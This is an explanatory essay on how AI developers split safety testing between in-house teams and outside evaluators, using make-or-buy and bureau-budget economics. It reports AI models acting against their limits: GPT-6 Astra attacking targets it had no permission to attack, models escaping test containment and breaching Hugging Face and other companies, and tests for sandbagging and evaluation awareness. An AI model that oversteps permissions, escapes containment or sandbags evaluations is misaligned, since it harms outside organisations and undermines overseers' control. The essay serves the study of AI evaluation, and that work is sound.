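# How incentives divide AI safety testing between in-house teams and outside evaluators

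## Who tests AI models for safety

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, in order to judge the risk of training, using or releasing it. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run many of these tests with their own staff. They give other tests to paid outside firms, nonprofit research groups and government institutes. The developers largely choose how to divide the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluation as resting on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

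### What a test looks like

Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, tests of a model's abilities usually cover automated cyberattacks, AI research the model does by itself, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

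One example is Zero Energy, a test from late 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

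AISI tested the models without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI also said that its scores show only the minimum the models can do. A better tester, or the same tester with more time, might get higher scores.

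Other tests look at how a model behaves when nobody has told it to cause harm. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran a simulated security exercise to test whether the model would attack only the targets it had permission to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that it did not always stay within those limits. Still other evaluations cover the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

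Developers can test a model during training, using a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model). They can also test it before their own employees and automated systems start to use it, and again before release, when testers and engineers often go through rounds of testing and fixing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have typically been given access shortly before public release, through an external interface. Testing at that stage is too late to prevent accidents that happen earlier, such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

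### The testers

In-house teams do the routine risk assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for instance, develops safety tests for the company's own models. These teams know how engineers built a model and where it tends to fail, and they have access to it before anyone else.

Contractors are outside evaluators that the developer pays. An example is the consulting firm Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Many smaller specialists are also contractors, since OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline.

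Nonprofit evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which focuses on how well models work without supervision, and SecureBio, which tests their abilities in biology. A nonprofit that charges a developer for an evaluation is also a contractor. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts model access and free usage from developers.

Government institutes answer to a state. The best known is Britain's AISI, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of such bodies, has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, according to its guidance document, NAAIMES (2026). Public funding does not guarantee these institutes access to models. AISI has typically tested models before release, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could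 withhold new AI models* cites reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### How outside testing began

Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in the summer of 2022. She told TIME in March 2024 that she left partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations and partly because she expected to be a more effective critic from outside. She founded ARC Evals as a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The project became independent as METR in December 2023.

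The outside evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, first studied whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to run copies of itself. To test this, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents, programs that let a language model use tools and act over many steps. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could finish only the easiest tasks.

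In 2024 critics complained that AI companies hardly used outside evaluators, despite what their public statements implied. The dates in METR's *Evaluation reports* fit the complaint. It lists a report on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and no other until one on GPT-4o in August 2024. The list is an imperfect measure, since some access may have produced no published report. But METR was still a major evaluator during this gap. A TIME profile published midway through it described METR as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies.

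Outside testing became more frequent afterwards. METR published six evaluations in partnership with developers between January and November 2025. By autumn 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

### Three forms of outside work

"Outside testing" covers jobs that have little in common. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three.

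One form of outside testing is independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions about a model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged such tests of the model's capacity for long unsupervised work, deception, planning biology lab work and offensive hacking, among other things. The testers got early checkpoints. Those working on cybersecurity and biology also got versions with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it produces before answering.

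Reviewing a developer's methodology requires less equipment from outside evaluators than running the tests themselves, but more judgement. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat that, so OpenAI showed outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the procedure in response to some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

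In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a structured survey. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, biologists worked through scenarios they had devised, using a version that answers any request, however harmful. They scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

For someone reading the results, these arrangements differ in who draws the conclusion. An independent evaluator draws its own, while a reviewer judges an experiment that OpenAI designed and ran. OpenAI also drew the conclusion from the evidence that the biologists supplied.

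### Skill and credibility

Developers use outside evaluators for two reasons, which are often confused. One is to get skills or capacity they lack. Few AI companies would keep a large staff of virologists, and even a well-staffed team can be short of people in the weeks before a release. The Frontier Model Forum, in its report on third-party assessments, calls this "supplementation" and notes that it lets developers avoid maintaining large standing teams in every risk area.

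The other reason is to obtain a judgement that people outside the firm will believe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need one, none of whom can inspect the technology themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points to a growing literature holding that evidence about a model is credible only if outsiders can examine it independently of the developer.

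A developer may want an outside expert for her skill or for her credibility. The difference would show if the developer hired her as an employee. It would still have her skill, and might benefit more from it because she would see more from the inside, but outsiders would value her opinion less, even though she knew just as much.

The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the difference. AISI's specialists took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public could rely only on OpenAI's word. By its own account, OpenAI had plenty of expertise, some of it from outside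 the company, and the safeguards may well have been sound. But no one selected independently of OpenAI had confirmed that they were.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that giving outsiders deeper access can make a test more rigorous and also increase the trust that governments and customers place in it. But these two aims can also conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Barnes, for example, learned the work during three years at OpenAI, a tie that a sceptic would want to know about.

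### Principals, agents and what they cannot see

Economists analyse arrangements like these as relations between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and has their own interests and information. ("Agent" here does not mean an AI agent.) Suppose an executive at a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a well-defended company network. She cannot run the test herself, so she, the principal, gives it to a tester, the agent. A week later she receives a single number, the share of attempts that succeeded.

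Hidden information is anything the tester knows that affects how a score should be interpreted, but that the person reading the score doesn't know. For example, the model may have refused a third of the tasks. Refusals count as failures in the score, but they don't show whether the model could have done the tasks. The transcripts may also suggest that the model recognised the test as a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a real case in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, which is reassuring, but the score alone would not show that Apollo found signs in 52% of those samples that the model suspected an evaluation.

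Hidden effort is how hard the tester tried. It is a big problem in AI testing because a model's measured ability depends on how much work goes into drawing it out. When AISI raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million could truthfully report the lower figure. The executive could write a token budget into the contract, but she would find it much harder to specify the rest of the effort, including the search for better prompts, the choice of tools and the hours spent working out why an attempt failed.

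In the standard principal-agent problem, the principal wants more effort than the agent wants to give. In safety testing, the principal may be an executive who doesn't mind much if the tester stops early, because a weak test produces a low risk score, which lets a release go ahead on schedule. The people she answers to might mind more.

The public, who bear much of the risk, and the investors, who have money in the firm, rely on a board or a similar body to watch over the company. Charnock and colleagues name OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as bodies to which evaluators could take serious concerns. The board relies on the executives, who rely on the in-house team. The outside evaluator usually comes last in this chain, at the company's invitation. For a model that needs deeper testing, OpenAI's safety framework promises outside evaluation only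 "when available and feasible", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets this as leaving the decision to OpenAI's leadership. A government institute answers to the state instead, though it still depends on the developer for access to the model.

Each party in the middle of the chain is an agent of the party above it and a principal to the party below it, and information can stay hidden at each link. This hardly matters when an evaluator is hired for its skill, because the in-house team that wants the answer is one link away and can question the evaluator directly. But an evaluator hired for credibility is supposed to inform people four links up, who did not choose it, cannot watch it work, and learn of its findings mostly through the company it tested.

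## Which tests are kept in-house and which are contracted out

A developer that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can hire virologists, or it can pay a firm that already employs them. Economists call this a make-or-buy decision and have studied such decisions since the 1930s, mostly in manufacturing and public services. Four of their theories give usable predictions about safety testing.

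### The cost of arranging a test

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that people form firms, rather than sign a separate contract for every task, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, and write and enforce a contract, whereas an employer can tell an employee what to do. Running a firm also has costs, which rise as the firm grows and its managers have more to oversee. A firm therefore takes on tasks until doing one more in-house would cost as much as buying it.

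In a hypothetical case, a developer releases three models a year and wants a biology test for each. Employing a virologist would cost $400,000 a year. A specialist firm charges $80,000 per test, and each time the developer spends another $30,000 on lawyers, security checks and engineers who set up access. Three tests cost $330,000, so the developer contracts them out. With four releases a year, the tests would cost $440,000, and employing the virologist would be cheaper.

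Coase's theory predicts that developers will contract out the tests that are cheap and quick to arrange. Time is often the tighter limit. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside biology test in which the team received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. METR (2026) had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers now get days where they used to get weeks, and they often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. An in-house team that checks a model repeatedly during training could hardly work under these conditions. Outside work bunches up just before release, as the theory would lead us to expect.

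Oliver Williamson, writing mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, argued that some purchases are harder to arrange than others mainly because they involve specialised assets, meaning things that are worth much less in any other use. Suppose a contractor spends $200,000 building test software around one developer's models, and nobody else would pay more than $50,000 for it. Once the contractor has spent the money, the developer can push the price down towards $50,000. A contractor who expects this will spend less on the software or turn down the job. The developer is at risk too, because it can't easily replace the contractor a week before a release.

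Uncertainty makes this worse, since the two sides must renegotiate the contract whenever something unforeseen happens. Frequency matters because an in-house team is a standing expense, worth paying only if the developer uses it often. Williamson's theory therefore predicts that developers will keep in-house the tests that they run often, that depend on their own systems and that keep changing, and will contract out tests that work on anyone's model.

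### What the contract leaves open

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the fact that no contract covers everything. They defined ownership as the right to decide what happens in situations the contract doesn't mention. Ownership matters because it affects how much each side will invest before the bargaining starts.

Suppose an outside team could develop a new test for $30,000, and the test would be worth $50,000 to the developer. Neither side can describe the test in advance, so they would have to agree on a price after the team has built it. If the team can't use the test anywhere else, an even split gives it $25,000, which is less than the test would cost to build, so it won't build it. If the team owns the test and could instead earn $20,000 by using it on other companies' models, it gets that $20,000 plus half of the remaining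 $30,000. That total of $35,000 is more than the test costs, so the team builds it.

So outsiders should invest in tests they own and can use on many models, and developers in tests that depend on things developers own, such as unreleased models, internal records and the computers used for training. OpenAI's contract terms strengthen this tendency, because the excerpts it published let a supplier reuse what it makes on the job for research but not commercially. Under those terms, the team in the example would lose its $20,000 fallback, although presumably not for a test it had brought along.

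When specialised work depends mostly on an outsider's ingenuity, Williamson would still bring it inside the firm. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, the outsider should keep control, because an employee would have less reason to come up with new ideas.

Hart, with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, applied this reasoning to public services in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). A government can run a prison with its own employees or pay a contractor to run it. Whoever runs the prison can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*). They can also put effort *i* into improvements worth *β*(*i*). The contract can't specify either. If each unit of effort costs 1, the parties stop at these points, where a prime mark means the extra amount gained or lost from one more unit:

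| | Effort to cut costs | Effort to improve quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for everyone | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *β*′ = 1 |
| Contractor | *c*′ = 1 | ½*β*′ = 1 |
| Employee | ½*λ*(*c*′ − *b*′) = 1 | ½*λβ*′ = 1 |

The contractor keeps every saving and ignores the lost quality, so it cuts costs too much. It also has to bargain with the government over improvements and gets only half their value. The employee needs permission for any change. If the government replaced her, it would lose a share *λ* (between 0 and 1) of her idea's value, and she gets only half of that share. She cuts costs less and improves quality less than the contractor does.

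In a hacking test, the quality at risk might be containment, which means keeping the AI model away from real computers. Suppose that skipping a check on the test network saves a contractor $10,000 but raises the expected damage to strangers by $50,000. The contractor will skip the check if the contract doesn't mention it. An employee would have to ask her manager, who would weigh the damage and refuse. Now suppose that devising a new attack takes $20,000 worth of effort and is worth $60,000 to the developer. The contractor can bargain for $30,000, so it will do the work. With *λ* at one half, an employee would get only $15,000, so she won't. The economic model predicts that developers will keep tests in-house when a hidden shortcut could do great harm, and will contract out the search for new ways to attack an AI model.

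Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model of government contracting may apply only partly to firms. The contractor's incentives would be the same, since they come from the fixed price and the gaps in the contract, but the manager's might differ. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assumed a government that cares about the whole loss of quality, while a developer may bear only part of the damage that an escaped AI model does to other companies. If the developer expects to bear a tenth, it counts the $50,000 loss as $5,000, and the manager approves the shortcut to save $10,000. In that case, bringing the test in-house doesn't prevent the shortcut.

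### Who tested what in late 2026

The table below covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI may divide the work differently. The OpenAI entries draw mainly on the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, by Turner (2026), describe tests in the November card. The cyber entry also draws on AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Anthropic entries draw mainly on the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the card for a later model. "Autonomy" means the ability to do AI research. Anyone named in an entry took part in that testing, but others may have too.

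| Risk area | OpenAI, in-house | OpenAI, outside | Anthropic, in-house | Anthropic, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and others | SecureBio, Sequitur Research | Portfolio of tests; for Mythos 5.2, an exercise with specialist teams | SecureBio's virology test |
| Cyber | OpenAI's own simulated networks | AISI, Irregular | Internal test suite | Irregular's test environments, up to July 2026 |
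| Autonomy | Five tests of AI self-improvement | METR, for the earlier GPT-5.4 | Measures of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | METR |
| Deception | Tests of honesty, and of whether monitors can catch misbehaviour | AISI, Apollo Research | Overall assessment of misalignment risk | METR's review left this out |

The autonomy row fits Williamson's argument well. thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of its five tests. In one, the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find out what went wrong. In another, it has to write a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip. An outside firm couldn't build either test without OpenAI's records or hardware, and would have little use for either one elsewhere. METR's tasks for Opus 5.5, by contrast, included a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which METR could give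 to any developer's model. The Virology Capabilities Test can also be reused, and SecureBio has scored models from both OpenAI and Anthropic on it.

Developers sometimes run portable tests themselves, though. OpenAI also ran an in-house test in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. The theory explains why a developer could buy such a test from an outside evaluator, but not why both would run one.

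OpenAI's work with AISI is harder for Williamson to explain, because it was specialised, repeated and unpredictable, the kind of work he expects a firm to bring in-house. From May to August 2025, AISI tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. The teams met roughly every week, and OpenAI built new configurations in response to what AISI found.

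OpenAI couldn't buy a British government institute. It could have hired people with similar skills, but perhaps not with the same knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may lack both data and expertise on classified subjects. Grossman and Hart's theory fits this case better than Williamson's, because the value lay in attacks that AISI's staff thought of. Williamson allowed for long-term relationships between separate organisations, but he expected them mainly where the assets were less specialised.

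The prediction about new attacks also holds, although the reason seems to be different. In July 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then found a way that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In the prison model, outsiders innovate more because they can bargain for half the gain. But the people who found these flaws worked for a government, and government employees have the weakest incentives in the model. Pride in their work or a sense of public duty, which the model doesn't include, may have motivated them.

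### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Because a company can't recall weights once people have copied them, OpenAI first needed to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. It concluded that an attacker could not.

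OpenAI's staff did the retraining themselves and asked outsiders to review it, partly because few others had the infrastructure to do it. OpenAI also saw little point in having others repeat similar work.

Avoiding repetition fits Coase's argument directly, because running an expensive experiment twice costs more than having someone review the first run. The lack of infrastructure is closer to Grossman and Hart's argument, although anyone could have the model after its release, so the scarce assets were the computing power and the experience of using it. OpenAI owned both. It could in principle have let an outside team run the retraining on its machines, and an embedded evaluator might work that way, but this would have raised security and scheduling problems that a review avoided.

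The reviewers saw transcripts of the tests and details of the retraining, and some of their suggestions changed the final procedure. The review came while the design could still change, which is when reviews do the most good, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

The Forum notes that reviewers can't catch mistakes in how a team carried out its tests, or problems that appear only while the tests run. Repeating tests often reveals such errors, along with scores that shift after small changes to a prompt. For gpt-oss, the most important uncertainty was whether OpenAI's staff had retrained the model as well as a determined attacker could. Reviewers could suggest methods that the staff had overlooked, but they would have had to try those methods to show what they could achieve.

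OpenAI hopes to use this kind of review wherever outsiders can't practically run a test themselves. If the experiments keep getting more expensive, such reviews may make up a growing share of the work, and outside evaluators would spend more time judging OpenAI's experiments and less running their own.

### When tests reached real companies

Cyber tests need containment, which costs money whether a developer or a contractor runs the test. In 2026, containment failed in both in-house and contracted tests.

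OpenAI's failure was the Hugging Face breach, which happened during its own safety testing in July. Three models were involved, and the breach took hours, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July.

The law firm Lowenstein reports that Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents, in each of which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's systems. All three involved a test environment supplied by a contractor.

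The contractor was Irregular, a security firm that builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. The machines running Claude had internet access, but the models had been told they didn't. By calling this a misunderstanding, Anthropic accepted part of the blame. Anthropic was also slow to notice the breaches, the earliest of which dated from April. It found that one only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look through its transcripts.

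Other customers had the same problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told four developers about it in late July. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and finally Google disclosed their cases separately over the following weeks. Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in its case. Irregular called the first three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and would not tell Martin whether the issue had affected any other clients. It published an account on 14 August but did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained of "marketing spin" in The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

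OpenAI therefore had one failure in Irregular's environment and a better-known one, the Hugging Face breach, in its own. It blamed no contractor for the breach. OpenAI wrote that the incident had exposed vulnerabilities, which it addressed with strict new controls on training and evaluation.

| | Where the test ran | What the developer blamed | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | Its own environment | Weaknesses in its own controls | Two-week pause in some training; tighter isolation and monitoring |
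| Anthropic, three incidents | Environment supplied by Irregular | A misunderstanding with Irregular | Suspended cyber tests; temporary halt in training; reorganisation |

The changes interrupted work at both companies. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting one big run on 28 August. Astra models now have to pass alignment tests before staff can use them internally, and the monitoring system can alert people who can stop a job. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations and notified the affected organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training and made organisational changes.

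These events don't clearly support the prison model, in which contractors cut quality to save money, because there is no public evidence that Irregular saved anything by leaving the connection open. Coase gives a simpler explanation. Dividing a test between two companies creates a handover, and in this case one side's instructions to the model didn't match the other side's network. An in-house team could make the same mistake, but it has one fewer handover where the mistake could happen.

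In-house testing had a different weakness. Irregular's environments lacked a barrier they should have had, while OpenAI's models got through a barrier that was in place. Moving a test in-house would help with missing barriers but not with models getting through existing ones, a problem that will probably get worse as models improve at hacking.

OpenAI's case also bears on who pays for the damage. A developer that expected to pay for only a small part of it would spend too little on containment, whoever ran the test. The former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes. But the developers lost weeks of training, which must matter a lot in a race to release models, so they may simply have underestimated the chance of an escape.

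Government testers make configuration mistakes too. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that an error in Zero Energy, its simulated company network, started the models further inside the network than intended. The error harmed no real company because AISI ran every test with the internet off. Any of the other testers could have used the same safeguard, a physical or software cut-off from the internet.

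Containment also affects how many testers the market can support. Building a secure test network is largely a one-off expense, so a contractor with four customers can spread it over all of them. Coase would count that as a reason to buy testing rather than do it in-house, but it also means that one faulty design reaches four developers. Not all the customers have left. thezvi lists Irregular, alongside AISI, among the outside cyber testers of GPT-6.2. OpenAI may have been satisfied with the repairs, or it may have had few alternatives.

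### Credibility as a reason to buy

These theories all assume that equally good work is worth the same whether an employee or an outsider does it. That is reasonable for a car part, but a claim that a dangerous product is safe is more credible when it comes from an outsider, and that credibility is one of the two reasons to hire one.

Credibility is easy to add to Coase's calculation. In the earlier example, a developer with four releases a year hired a virologist for $400,000 because four outside tests would have cost $440,000. Suppose customers and officials trust an outside result more, and this trust is worth $20,000 per test to the developer. The net cost of the outside tests is then $360,000, so the developer buys them instead of hiring the virologist.

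The best evidence that something like this happens is that, in every row of the table, OpenAI has had both its own staff and outsiders work on the same risk. Under a make-or-buy theory, we would normally expect one or the other. Developers say that trust is part of the purpose of outside testing. OpenAI has described it as a way to guard against "self-confirmation" and to build confidence in its safeguards.

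But duplicate testing also finds mistakes, and a developer might pay for that even if nobody else saw the results. With its separate biology filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a SecureBio test about evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, but SecureBio had found a weakness in the model's own refusals, which serve as a second line of defence. The evaluators also reached different conclusions about the model's biological abilities. By thezvi's account, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio got mixed results.

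A developer could get some of this by setting up a second in-house team. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that internal assessors can do open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the people who ran the first tests. But a second in-house team can't provide assurance from someone who doesn't work for the developer.

Credibility seems to be the main motive for METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. METR examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could watch its own engineers every day, while METR had five tasks, two weeks of access to the model, and whatever else Anthropic told it. METR's experience with such tests may well have added something, but Anthropic is unlikely to have needed METR to learn how fast its own staff were working. Anthropic concluded that no sustained doubling in the pace of development was attributable to AI, and then noted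 that external testing was consistent with this.

Outside testers are also free to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. In November thezvi objected to Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold concerning automated AI research. He pointed to a report from a few days earlier in which METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. The estimate concerned a somewhat different internal model, so it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, but without it readers would have had only the company's judgement.

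The objection is therefore partly right. Cost, specialised assets and ownership explain fairly well which tests outsiders can run, and credibility helps explain why developers pay outsiders to repeat tests they have already run. These practical limits can conflict with the need for credibility, most strongly in tests of AI self-improvement. OpenAI used its own tests to decide that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for this ability and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not. People may readily believe the first finding because it was unwelcome to OpenAI. Anyone who doubted the second would need OpenAI's chips and failed experiments to repeat all the tests behind it.

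## Budget models of government agencies

A cost comparison can show whether to employ a tester, but not how much testing a permanent body will do. The head of that body usually knows the most about this and has a stake in the answer. Political economists have studied the problem in government agencies since the 1960s. They call an agency funded by a yearly grant rather than by sales a bureau, and whoever provides the grant its sponsor. A safety team inside a firm is also funded by a grant, though its sponsor seeks profit.

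### Niskanen's bureau

The best-known model comes from the American economist William Niskanen, who gave a first version in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest total budget she can get. He argued that salary, reputation, power and the ability to change things all rise with the budget, so even an official who cares only about the public interest would want more money.

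Suppose a government sets up an institute to test AI models. *Q* is the number of tests it does in a year, and money is in thousands of pounds. The government would pay up to *B* for the tests, and they cost at least *C*:

*B* = *aQ* − *bQ*²

*C* = *cQ* + *dQ*²

The *b* term makes each extra test worth less than the one before, and the *d* term makes each one cost more, perhaps because the institute has to recruit scarcer specialists. The head knows the costs, which the government doesn't, and she also knows what the government would pay. She makes a single offer of a set number of tests for a set sum. If the government refuses, it gets no tests, so it accepts any offer that leaves it no worse off than having none.

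Let *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 20 and *d* = 1, with money in thousands of pounds. One more test is then worth 100 − 2*Q* and costs 20 + 2*Q*. The two are equal at 20 tests, which is the efficient output. Twenty tests are worth £1.6 million and cost £800,000, a gain of £800,000.

The head would like to do 50 tests, because *B* is largest there, at £2.5 million. But 50 tests would cost £3.5 million, and she couldn't deliver them. The largest budget that covers its own costs is the one where *B* equals *C*:

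100*Q* − *Q*² = 20*Q* + *Q*², so *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*) = 40

The institute runs 40 tests, twice the efficient number, for £2.4 million. The last test costs about £100,000 and is worth about £20,000, and the losses on the second 20 tests cancel the gain from the first 20. An auditor would still find no waste, because each test costs as little as possible.

The result changes if costs rise more slowly. With *d* at 0.25, the efficient output is 32 tests, and 50 tests cost only £1.625 million. The head can now have the £2.5 million she wanted, which is £875,000 more than the tests cost. She stops at 50 because the government would pay nothing for another test, so her output is limited by the sponsor's demand and not by the bureau's costs. Niskanen expected the head of such a bureau to have no interest in finding its lowest possible cost, and to make sure it spends its whole budget. He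 thought new bureaus would watch their costs closely, while older ones, or those facing a rapid rise in demand, would not.

### Slack instead of size

A large budget isn't much use to an official who has to spend it all on her duties. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* compares two officials, Abe and Bernie. Abe has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Most people would rather be Bernie, who has $1 million and no duties.

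Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had built a model on this idea in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974). Their official maximises slack, the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. In the example, *B* − *C* is largest at 20 tests, so the institute runs the efficient number of tests. But its head asks for £1.6 million, the most the government would pay, when £800,000 would be enough. She can spend the rest on extra staff, better offices or research that interests her.

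How the government should control the institute depends on what its head wants. If she wants the institute to be large, the government should cut the number of tests, and looking for waste will achieve nothing. If she wants slack, the number of tests is already right and the government should look for waste.

### A sponsor that bargains

The sponsor is oddly passive in both models. Conybeare pointed out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can price-discriminate perfectly, which means charging the sponsor the full value of every unit. In the example, the institute would collect about £99,000 for the first test and £21,000 for the fortieth. If the institute charged a single price for all tests, the government would keep some of the gain.

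*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) rebuilds the model around a single price. It gives the final decision to a legislative committee and compares two ways for the committee to oversee the bureau.

In one model, the committee says in advance how many tests it would buy at each price. The head of the institute then looks for the price that brings in the most money. At £50,000 a test, the committee buys 25 for £1.25 million. Those tests are worth £1.875 million to the committee, so it gains £625,000.

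In the other case, the committee keeps quiet and makes the head say first how many tests she would do at each possible price. She wants the largest budget at any price, so she offers as many tests as that price will cover, which reveals her true average cost. The committee then picks the best combination for itself, 20 tests at £40,000 each. The output is efficient, and the government keeps the full gain of £800,000.

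Miller and Moe also replaced the bureau with a private contractor that has no competitors, to test Niskanen's proposal to contract out public services. The contractor seeks profit, so it limits output to keep the price high. The table shows the example under each of these cases, with money in thousands of pounds.

| Who does the tests, and how the price is set | Tests | Government pays | Lowest cost | Government's net gain |
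|---|---|---|---|---|
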